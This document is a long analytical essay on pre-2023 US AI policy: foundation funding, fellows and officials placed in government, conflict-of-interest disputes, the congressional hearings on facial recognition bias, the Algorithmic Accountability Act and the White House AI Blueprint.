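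Open Philanthropy's defenders can reply that hardly anyone else would have paid. In 2016 the only other private funder of similar size that Karnofsky knew of was Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI. Muehlhauser later wrote that relatively few people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI. He thought this understandable, because the issues were speculative and further ahead than most organisations planned. If no one else would have funded this work, Open Philanthropy added a view that officials would otherwise seldom have heard. It also funded organisations other than its allies. The 37 grants went to Stanford, MIT, the World Economic Forum and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, among others, though only one went to a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

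People in the field also disagreed, sometimes over Open Philanthropy itself. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument about its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the danger. Defenders answered that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say over safety. The defence of the policy grants relies on the opposite assumption, that other donors were not available. Both assumptions could be true, because OpenAI had billionaire backers and a think tank studying AI accidents did not.

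Disagreements like this were hard to settle because a foundation trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has nothing comparable to the carbon emissions or bird counts that an environmental charity can track. It has to judge grants largely by its own theory of how AI will develop, so a mistake in the largest funder's theory could affect the whole field.

The claim that hardly anyone else would pay is most convincing for research on loss of control. It is less convincing for research on AI accidents and security, since within a year of CSET's opening Hewlett was willing to pay it to study accidents in cyber operations. A foundation with no special interest in AGI could see the value of safety research on a danger that governments already recognised.

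## How specialists moved into government

Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in early 2021, where he hired Ben Buchanan, a senior researcher at the centre. Other specialists came to Washington on paid fellowships, and one ran for Congress. Specialists working in government could draft a memo or a clause of a bill themselves, whereas a think tank has to persuade someone else to do it. Critics later accused the specialists' funders of buying influence, though many of the placements they criticised began after 2022.

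### How each route works

| Route | Who chooses the person | Who pays | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellowship | A sponsor picks the fellows, and an office agrees to take one | The sponsor | The fellow may not do work that benefits the sponsor |
| Personnel loan | A federal agency and the person's employer | Either or both | Two years, which the agency can extend to four |
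| Political appointment | The president or senior officials | The government | The next president can replace the appointee |
| Election | Voters | Donors and outside groups pay for the campaign | Outside groups may not coordinate with the candidate |

Congress bars members from running their offices on private money or donated labour, but makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist who offers to work for the Science Committee for a year while her employer, a drug company, keeps paying her. The Science Committee may accept, as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

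The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* similarly bars a fellow funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. The fellow's supervisor must also publicly report who is paying and how much, which the House does not require.

Fellows do much the same work as regular staff. *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, TechCongress' advertisement for one of the main programmes, lists writing legislation and preparing hearings among the duties. Offices have good reason to accept the help, since House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to a Brookings Institution count cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

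The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency and the employer sign an agreement that sets out the goals of the loan and how they will split the cost, of which the agency may pay all, some or none. Borrowed staff are subject to federal conflict-of-interest laws. They can lead projects but cannot formally rate or discipline federal staff. Agencies do not have to send these agreements to OPM, so an outsider who wants to know how many AI specialists are on loan has to ask each agency.

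A political appointee works directly for the administration on a government salary. Most White House advisers do not need Senate approval, so a president can quickly move a specialist into a senior post. The appointee also has some influence over hiring.

### Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan

Before he founded CSET, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency for the intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018. He held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, according to an April 2026 Washington Examiner report that drew on government records. While there, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help write the administration's AI policies. Buchanan had already warned a House subcommittee about AI safety in 2018.

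Open Philanthropy had funded the centre Buchanan came from, but the records show that the federal government paid for his White House work. Georgetown University kept him on its payroll, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

This arrangement still leaves some reasons for concern. A loan agreement is supposed to guarantee that the employee can return to the old job or a comparable one. Somebody who expects to return to a centre with one main donor may hesitate to annoy that donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. Federal law bars a borrowed official from taking part in matters in which their employer has a financial interest. Buchanan's employer was a university, so the law probably does not cover the investments of a person who funds a foundation that funds a centre there.

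### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. These controls are the best test of what specialists achieved by moving into government before 2023, because they had large consequences and former CSET staff were in a position to influence them.

The news outlet Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the administration's chip restrictions, as the Washington Examiner notes. Matheny had left the White House four months before the Commerce Department issued the rules, so he could have influenced only the earlier work. The rules covered the chip-making machines that CSET's analysts had identified as a point of control. The analysts had also advised waiting for the Netherlands and Japan to join in, but the administration acted first and reached an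 understanding with them only in early 2023.

The Commerce Department said that China used advanced chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurately, and to abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

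The department's reasons for the controls arguably included misuse, since a government that uses AI to design weapons or track a persecuted minority is misusing it, but they did not include accidents or loss of control. An official who had never heard of AI safety could have given all of them, and many people supported the controls only because they wanted to contain China.

Someone worried about losing control of AI might also have supported the chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that many effective altruists favour them because China concentrates on military uses of AI and puts few limits on research. If Chinese laboratories fall behind, American ones may also feel freer to spend time on testing. But China might respond by building its own chip industry and become less willing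 to discuss AI accidents with a country that was trying to hold it back. The controls were also an attempt to preserve the technological superiority that Open Philanthropy had wanted officials to think less about.

The controls are therefore weak evidence about whether Buchanan's concern for safety affected the result. The October rules did not require American companies to test the models they trained on these chips. Such a requirement would have been much stronger evidence, because people focused only on China had no obvious reason to ask for it.

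The October 2022 export controls on China could have benefited Anthropic, in which Dustin Moskovitz had invested, since limits on Chinese competitors could help any American AI company. But Anthropic had no product on the market then, so it had much less to gain than it did later. In 2025 it urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. That year the administration withdrew a January 2025 rule on chip sales to most of the world, but the 2022 controls on China remained in effect.

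### Three fellowship programmes

TechCongress, which places engineers and other technologists in Congress, has existed since 2015, according to its *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that it had placed nearly 140 people by its eleventh year. The programme takes no money from technology companies, caps each funder's share of its budget at 20 percent, and says that funders have no influence over which fellows it chooses or where they go. AI is only one of the subjects it covers, which range from encryption to health records.

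Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship concentrated on AI and biosecurity. Its first class of fifteen began work in the summer of 2022. The class cost $2,869,940 by Open Philanthropy's account, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of the host organisations and the cost of running the programme. For the next round, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered $105,000 a year to experienced fellows and $70,000 to junior ones, plus $15,000 for health care. Applicants also got training in policy work, introductions to possible hosts and coaching for interviews. Anyone who could not persuade a host to accept them in time would have to leave the programme. All fifteen in the first class found a place.

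In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session about the programme, the organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited" to fund people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. They contrasted this preference with TechCongress, but said they also looked for an aptitude for policy work.

According to Open Philanthropy's biographies of the first class, ten of the fifteen fellows joined think tanks, three went to federal agencies and two went to Congress. Two of the three agency fellows specialised in biosecurity, so only three of its AI fellows worked inside government in 2022.

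| Person | Route | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Political appointment | White House | March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Ben Buchanan | Loan from Georgetown University | White House | From 2021 |
| Max Katz | Open Philanthropy fellowship in AI | Senator Martin Heinrich's office | From summer 2022 |
| Julia Pan | Open Philanthropy fellowship in AI | Senate Commerce subcommittee on space and science | From summer 2022 |
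| Lisa Einstein | Open Philanthropy fellowship in AI | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | From summer 2022 |
| Jess Rogers | Open Philanthropy fellowship in biosecurity | Defense Department | From summer 2022 |
| Katarina Watney | Open Philanthropy fellowship in biosecurity | Department of Health and Human Services | From summer 2022 |
| Fellows not named in press summaries | Fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy | Offices of Senators Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal; State Department; House Science Committee | In post by October 2023 |

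The biographies of Katz, Pan and Einstein list no earlier job at an organisation devoted to AI safety. Katz was an astrophysicist who had worked for the chip company Nvidia. People who had worked at AI safety organisations mostly went to think tanks. Di Cooke, who had worked at GovAI and at a Cambridge centre on existential risk, joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Another AI fellow, Michael Yang, joined a civil liberties group's project on fairness in public technology, which was closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

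These fellows arrived too late to affect the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. None of them worked for Rob Portman or Gary Peters, the sponsors of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. But Katz's job included supporting the Senate AI Caucus, so he may well have helped senators prepare for the much busier year that followed.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, then took over this kind of placement. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine as saying that Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed money, according to the Washington Examiner. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes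 had both worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on its advisory board for a time.

#### What Politico reported in 2023

These fellowships are best known from an October 2023 Politico article by Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarizes the article, lists nine places in government that had a fellow. They included the offices of Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

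Five of those nine places, including the offices of Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, do not appear in the 2022 class. At the end of 2022, the programme had one fellow in a senator's personal office. The article is therefore good evidence about Congress after ChatGPT, when members suddenly wanted help with AI, but readers could easily mistake it for an account of how AI first got onto the agenda.

Lazzaro attributes the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, as do several other press accounts. That explanation fits the agencies, but in Congress, the House and Senate ethics committees treat fellowships as exceptions to their own rules on private support. Either chamber could therefore tighten the terms without changing the act.

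### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Carrick Flynn had worked on AI policy as an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI. In 2022 he sought the Democratic nomination for Oregon's new 6th congressional district, but his campaign was barely about AI. In March his campaign manager said he was running so that the country would "never go through another pandemic like this again", according to Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022). COVID-19 was still killing Americans, so voters already knew that a pandemic was a real danger.

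Most of the money behind Flynn came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent donor to effective altruist causes. By the end of June, he had supplied $23 million of the $28 million raised by Protect Our Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reports that the group spent more than $11 million on the race. About $940,000 of that paid for attacks on Andrea Salinas, a state representative and Flynn's strongest rival.

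Some of the money reached the race indirectly. Justice Unites Us, a super PAC set up to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. The group did not have to disclose until after the primary that the money came from Protect Our Future, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

Flynn's opponents made the spending an issue. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2022), reported that six of them jointly condemned the House Majority PAC, a group close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, for backing him in a contested primary. One of the six, the engineer Matt West, also filed a Federal Election Commission complaint alleging that Flynn and Bankman-Fried had illegally coordinated. Flynn's spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that the two men had never met and that the accusation was "all fabricated".

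Salinas won the primary on 17 May with 26,101 votes to Flynn's 13,052. OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) reports that super PACs spent more than $12 million on Flynn's behalf, which works out at over $900 per vote. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

A victory would have given the House a member who had studied AI governance professionally. The defeat suggests that a rich supporter could make an unknown candidate competitive but could also become the main thing voters heard about him. Open Philanthropy had placed fifteen fellows that summer for roughly a quarter of the money and with almost no publicity. The fellows had no vote in Congress, though, and their hosts could ignore their advice.

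### The conflict-of-interest dispute

POGO had worried about outside-funded fellows long before AI was involved. Its 2016 investigation, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, examined 2,014 Senate forms and found several fellows whose work overlapped with their sponsors' interests. In a follow-up, POGO described a fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society while working on an energy bill that the society endorsed. POGO also compared the forms with a list of 230 Senate placements that a science association arranged between 2008 and 2018, and found that only 30 percent of those fellows had filed both forms the Senate required.

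Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, later made the same criticism of Horizon. He told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to potentially write the laws for its own field, and called this a conflict of interest.

Whether such a fellow breaks the Senate's rule depends on what counts as a funder's "interest". Open Philanthropy had an interest in AI policy because it thought AI could cause a catastrophe. If that kind of interest counts, its fellows could not have worked on AI, and a charity that cared about cancer could not have sponsored a doctor to work on health bills. If only a financial interest counts, the foundation itself had little to gain, but Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes the case more like the one about the drug company. The Senate's published guidance does not resolve the question, and Stretton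 assumes an answer when describing the fellows as the industry's staff.

Ted Cruz directed his criticism at the executive branch, writing on 1 July 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce and Transportation Departments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* summarises his charge that AI companies were using personnel loans to shape policy "from the inside" and keep out competitors. He argued that the public could not see this happening because nobody collected the loan agreements centrally. In September he wrote to Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to ask what part RAND had played in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists some of his questions.

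Cruz was right that the loans were hard to trace, but he had little evidence of his own. In its footnotes on outside influence, his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites mainly press reports, including the Politico article. He also grouped together people paid by Moskovitz and associates of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as examples of large AI companies steering policy, though the two groups were interested in different problems. In 2022, Schmidt's associates were working in a White House science office concerned with algorithmic discrimination, a central subject of AI ethics.

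According to the letter, the National Science Foundation had asked for money to help support 1,630 positions filled through these loans, so borrowing outside experts was routine there. The AI placements were unusual because so many of the experts had a connection to one donor.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The payment records partly support his account, because the government paid for his time on loan, but they can't show whose advice he took.

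Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves each fellow's work to the host. Its placements give some support to the claim of political balance. By 2025 it had sent nine fellows to Republican offices in Congress and six to Democratic ones. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. The organisers of the 2022 programme, however, had openly favoured people who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns. A funder that chooses people this way does not need to instruct them afterwards, so evidence that nobody gave instructions would answer only part of the criticism.

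To show control, an investigator would need evidence about particular decisions. The most direct evidence would be messages between a funder and a fellow about a pending bill. Successive drafts of a bill could also show that a fellow added a funder's proposal that the sponsor had previously opposed or shown no interest in. To avoid such contact, POGO limits its conversations with its own congressional fellows to matters such as pay and administration. It also publishes their stipends. If Horizon and Open Philanthropy had done the same from the start, their denials would have been easier to check.

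Comparing offices with and without fellows would be a less reliable way to measure the fellows' influence, because members who already care about AI are more likely to want an AI fellow. For example, Heinrich co-founded the Senate AI Caucus three years before Katz joined his office, so his later work on AI legislation is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced him.

The best evidence is also easier to get from agencies than from Congress. A journalist can request an agency's loan agreements and emails under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the details of Buchanan's pay became public. The act does not apply to Congress, and House offices do not have to report who pays their fellows.

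## Civil rights groups and industry as rival voices

Between May 2019 and January 2020, the House Oversight Committee held three hearings on facial recognition. By then, several committees had heard questions about losing control of AI, but none had held a hearing mainly about it. Civil rights groups could show members an existing harm and tell them how large it was. Vendors and their trade groups replied that the technology was improving quickly and that Congress should fund better testing instead of banning it.

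### Measuring errors in face software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to this because about 80 percent of the people in one and 86 percent in another had lighter skin. The researchers built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

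| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Companies that reported only their overall results could have advertised accuracy of 88 to 94 percent. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the collection but accounted for at least 61 percent of each program's mistakes.

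Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor photographs might explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and skin types varied widely, and found the same pattern. Every mistake Microsoft's program made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

Critics of facial recognition cited these results widely, but the study had tested software that guesses a person's sex from one photograph. Facial recognition is a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) made this point that December in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, which reported NIST's own tests.

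A facial recognition program converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, which can treat groups unequally. For example, if a program tends to give higher scores to photos of two different Asian women than to photos of two different white men, the same threshold will produce more false matches among the women.

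NIST ran 189 programs on 18.27 million photographs from government files, including mugshots and visa applications. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several programs developed in China did well on East Asian faces, so NIST suggested that more diverse training data might reduce the gaps, though it had not tested for causes.

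The Security Industry Association (2020), whose members sell facial recognition technology, thought the test results showed that the technology worked far better across racial groups than people had heard. The association's lobbyist, Jake Parker, told Congress that only four of 116 programs tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group.

Parker's figure and NIST's are compatible. If a program wrongly matches one pair of white men in 100,000 and one pair of black women in 1,000, the second rate is a hundred times the first but is still only 0.1 percent. That rate might be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but in a search through a million mugshots it would produce about a thousand wrong matches, so an operator would need a much stricter threshold. Parker's side also had a good point about the best programs, some of which showed no detectable difference between groups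 in such searches.

### The House Oversight hearings

Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the committee, had a personal reason to hold the hearings. After Freddie Gray's death at the hands of Baltimore police in 2015, Cummings walked with protesters, and later learned that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest some of them. The transcript of the first hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), shows that the senior Republican, Jim Jordan of Ohio, was equally alarmed and compared the technology to George Orwell's *1984*.

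The witnesses made specific proposals. Buolamwini, Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school and Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, wanted Congress to ban general scanning of crowds and to make police show probable cause before searching for a particular suspect. Cedric Alexander, who had spent 40 years in policing, thought a citywide ban like the one San Francisco had just adopted was an understandable overreaction.

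Garvie's research suggested that a better program would not be enough. New York police had searched for a beer thief using a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, and had pasted other people's eyes or mouths onto pictures of suspects. According to NIST's report, investigators also often set no threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even when the suspect is not in the database. The outcome then depends on the officer who chooses among them.

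Members also heard about people harmed by the technology. Guliani described Willie Lynch, a black man in Florida who was convicted over a $50 drug sale after police relied on a low-confidence match. Lynch could not get the information he needed to challenge the program's reliability. Buolamwini described a student at Brown University who received death threats after a misidentification linked her to the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka.

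The ACLU's most effective evidence was probably a test it ran on members of Congress. It used Amazon's software to compare their photographs with 25,000 mugshots and got 28 false matches, including three members of the committee. One of the three, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, said at the third hearing that he had not been paying attention to the issue until the test. This is unusually direct evidence of agenda-setting, because a legislator named the event that caught his attention.

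Charles Romine of NIST also told the committee at its second hearing, in June 2019, that a report on demographic differences was coming (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition*, 2019). He returned in January 2020 to present it.

By then Cummings had died, and Carolyn Maloney of New York chaired the committee. At that third hearing, she promised to introduce a bill "in the very near future", and Jordan said Republicans were working on one as well (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, 2020). Congress had not passed a general law on facial recognition by the end of 2022.

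The two parties agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Jordan wanted to restrain the government without hampering private companies, but Maloney had called the hearing to examine private companies. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, wanted to protect the technology as a tool for solving crimes. After the first hearing, IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules* quoted a speaker, apparently Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, as saying that the opposition was also bipartisan, because technology companies had "captured" many members of both parties. The pandemic disrupted Congress two months after the third hearing, which probably made legislation harder to pass.

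### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In April 2019, Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The bill had a much wider scope, covering many kinds of automated decisions, including who gets a job or a mortgage. Wyden (2019) told the Senate that algorithms "can be as discriminatory as the humans they have begun to replace".

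The bill directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules for large companies. It covered those with more than $50 million in revenue or with data on at least a million consumers or devices, according to New (2019), in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*. A mortgage lender of that size would have had to do the following:

- describe how its approval software was designed and what data it learned from
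- assess the software's effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security
- evaluate how well its information systems protected consumers' personal data
- correct the problems it found

The lender could have kept the assessment private, but the FTC could have treated a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice. A police department that used facial recognition would not have had these duties, because the FTC's authority covers companies.

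New wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. He objected that a risky decision deserves scrutiny whether a person or a program makes it. He also thought the definition of high risk was too broad, because it could cover a clothing shop that used data on customers' gender to plan its floor space. His third objection was that the sponsors had not explained how a company that updates its software constantly would know when to do a new assessment.

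The last two objections are valid criticisms of the drafting. The first is weaker, because one faulty program can repeat the same mistake on thousands of applicants who cannot see it. New instead proposed voluntary assessments that would earn a company some protection from liability.

Neither chamber acted on the bill. In the House it had 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), and it died in a subcommittee. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists no major action in the Senate after the day Wyden introduced it.

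The sponsors tried again in February 2022. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2022) says they had consulted dozens of experts and clarified which companies and algorithms the bill covered. The new version concentrated on "critical decisions" in areas such as housing and health care. It also provided for 75 more FTC staff and a public repository of the systems companies used, which answered New's complaint that consumers would learn nothing from secret assessments.

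The second bill was dead by 3 January 2023, according to BillTrack50's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The reasons are partly guesswork, since no committee held a vote that would have made members explain their positions. The lack of Republican sponsors surely mattered, especially in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Democrats controlled the House during both attempts and could have moved the bill through committee there. They may have had other priorities, or doubts about regulating so many companies at once.

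The bill would also have been hard to add to the defence act. It created duties for private companies under consumer law, which placed it with the commerce committees and gave companies a reason to oppose it. The sponsors' successor bills in 2023 and 2025 also went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Supporters of the civil rights approach had more success in the White House, although this produced no binding rules. In October 2021, Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at OSTP, called for a bill of rights for an automated world, and OSTP published one on 4 October 2022. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) announced it as a guide to designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public's rights. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, had co-edited the conference proceedings that included *Gender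 Shades*, so she knew this research first-hand.

Four of the Blueprint's five principles concern discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the chance to deal with a person instead of a machine. The other, listed first, is that systems should be safe and effective. Developers should therefore test a system before release, identify and reduce its risks, and keep monitoring it, according to JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI*. Someone worried about losing control of AI could have asked for the same steps, though the Blueprint presents them as protection for the public's civil rights.

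The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), states in a legal notice that it is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". OSTP has no power to regulate companies. If a biased program rejected someone's apartment application, that person could not sue under the Blueprint, though existing discrimination law might help.

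In October 2022, the Commerce Department issued binding limits on chip sales to China three days after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Congress had long ago given the department power over exports, but no agency had comparable power over automated decisions. The difference in legal force therefore shows how much easier it was to act on AI as a security problem, but it is poor evidence that the White House cared less about civil rights.

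### What companies and trade groups wanted

At the January 2020 hearing, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that included New's centre, made requests to Congress that were fairly typical of the industry's allies. He wanted NIST to test more facial recognition systems, the government to set accuracy standards for those it bought, and Congress to fund research and the use of the technology in federal buildings. He opposed bans and moratoriums, and wanted a national privacy law that would override state laws and would not let individuals sue companies.

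Castro did support some rules, including oversight of police surveillance at protests and a requirement that authorities get a warrant before tracking people's movements. These limits would have applied mainly to the government, while companies would have followed a uniform national law and their own voluntary guidelines. Parker similarly asked for more NIST funding and opposed bans, and neither man requested a new regulator.

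Other companies and trade groups had taken similar positions on AI in general. In 2016 the Chamber of Commerce supported research and opposed broad regulation, BSA endorsed an advisory committee, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI told Congress that existing agencies would be sufficient.

Voluntary testing lets companies opt out, as Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute pointed out at the same hearing. Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST, saying it could not adapt the program to NIST's test, so outsiders had no NIST results for the product that had matched members of Congress to mugshots. Whittaker also warned that narrow standards could "mask harm", because a company could pass an accuracy test and then sell its product to a landlord who used it to harass tenants.

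Lobbying records are of limited help here. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* reports an analysis by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, that found 123 companies, universities and trade associations spent $94 million on federal lobbying that included AI in the first three months of 2023. Federal disclosure forms list the issues an organisation lobbied on but do not divide its spending among them, so a company that spent $5 million mostly on taxes and mentioned AI once would add the full $5 million to the total. The figure also covers a period just after ChatGPT's release, so it is of little use for judging earlier years.

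By the end of 2022, Congress had given industry much of what it asked for, including authorised research funds, a larger role for NIST and a voluntary framework, but had not overridden state laws. This is consistent with effective lobbying, but blocking a bill in Congress takes much less influence than passing one. AI safety organisations had also asked for research and measurement, so the same laws could count as their success.

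### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about distant catastrophe have drawn officials away from people whom AI already harms. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, expressed this concern to the Los Angeles Times in July 2023, after Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned legislators about existential threats. The argument needs four premises:

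1. Officials have little time for AI, so attention to one danger reduces attention to another.
2. Warnings about catastrophe take up a large share of that time.
3. Without those warnings, officials would spend the time on present harms.
4. The extra attention would lead to better protection.

The first premise is reasonable for a single legislator, and Kingdon's framework assumes something like it. It is less convincing for Congress as a whole, because different committees handled facial recognition and catastrophic risk.

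Before 2023, Congress paid more attention to harms such as bias and loss of privacy than to loss of control over AI. In addition to the three hearings on facial recognition, the House Science Committee had held one on ethics. The sponsors of the FUTURE of AI Act had named bias and privacy as concerns but not loss of control. At the hearings where members asked about loss of control, the subject usually took up a few minutes.

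A March 2022 review of federal AI policy by the law firm Nixon Peabody offers a rough test of the third premise. The firm listed eight noteworthy measures that had passed at least one chamber of Congress. Four mainly supported research or technological competitiveness, and four concerned the government's own use of AI or data. None dealt mainly with catastrophic risk, and none would have required companies to check their algorithms for bias. The firm chose the measures for its clients, so they are not a representative sample, but they suggest that if anything was crowding out civil rights in Congress, it was competitiveness and national security.

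The fourth premise is also poorly supported. Both parties gave facial recognition sustained attention, but no law resulted. New's objections to the Algorithmic Accountability Act concerned cost, scope and fairness to companies, and would have been just as strong without any discussion of superintelligence.

Congress enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, just before the second accountability bill died. The act only told officials to assess risks and make plans, so companies had little reason to fight it. At least two senators took an interest in both catastrophic risk and algorithmic accountability. Martin Heinrich, who had co-founded the Senate AI Caucus, cosponsored the 2022 accountability bill. Gary Peters, who sponsored the catastrophe act, cosponsored the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023).

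The idea that existential risk drew attention away from civil rights is therefore a poor explanation for Congress's failure to pass civil rights protections before 2023. This does not refute Schaake, who was talking about 2023 itself, when existential risk was receiving far more attention.

### Common requests and conflicts

People worried about present harms often asked for the same things as people worried about catastrophe. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to report how well their systems worked for different groups, and Jack Clark of OpenAI wanted the government to measure what AI systems could do. NIST's facial recognition programme did both, testing systems independently and publishing the results for each one. The impact assessments in the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required the kind of documentation that someone investigating an AI accident would also need.

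The two groups nevertheless disagreed about whether better performance makes a system safer. Engineers worried about accidents usually see fewer mistakes as an improvement. Whittaker told the committee that accuracy would not make facial recognition safe, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, agreed. He worried less that the software would misidentify Gomez than that the government would misuse a correct identification. A moratorium would address that fear in a way that better testing would not.

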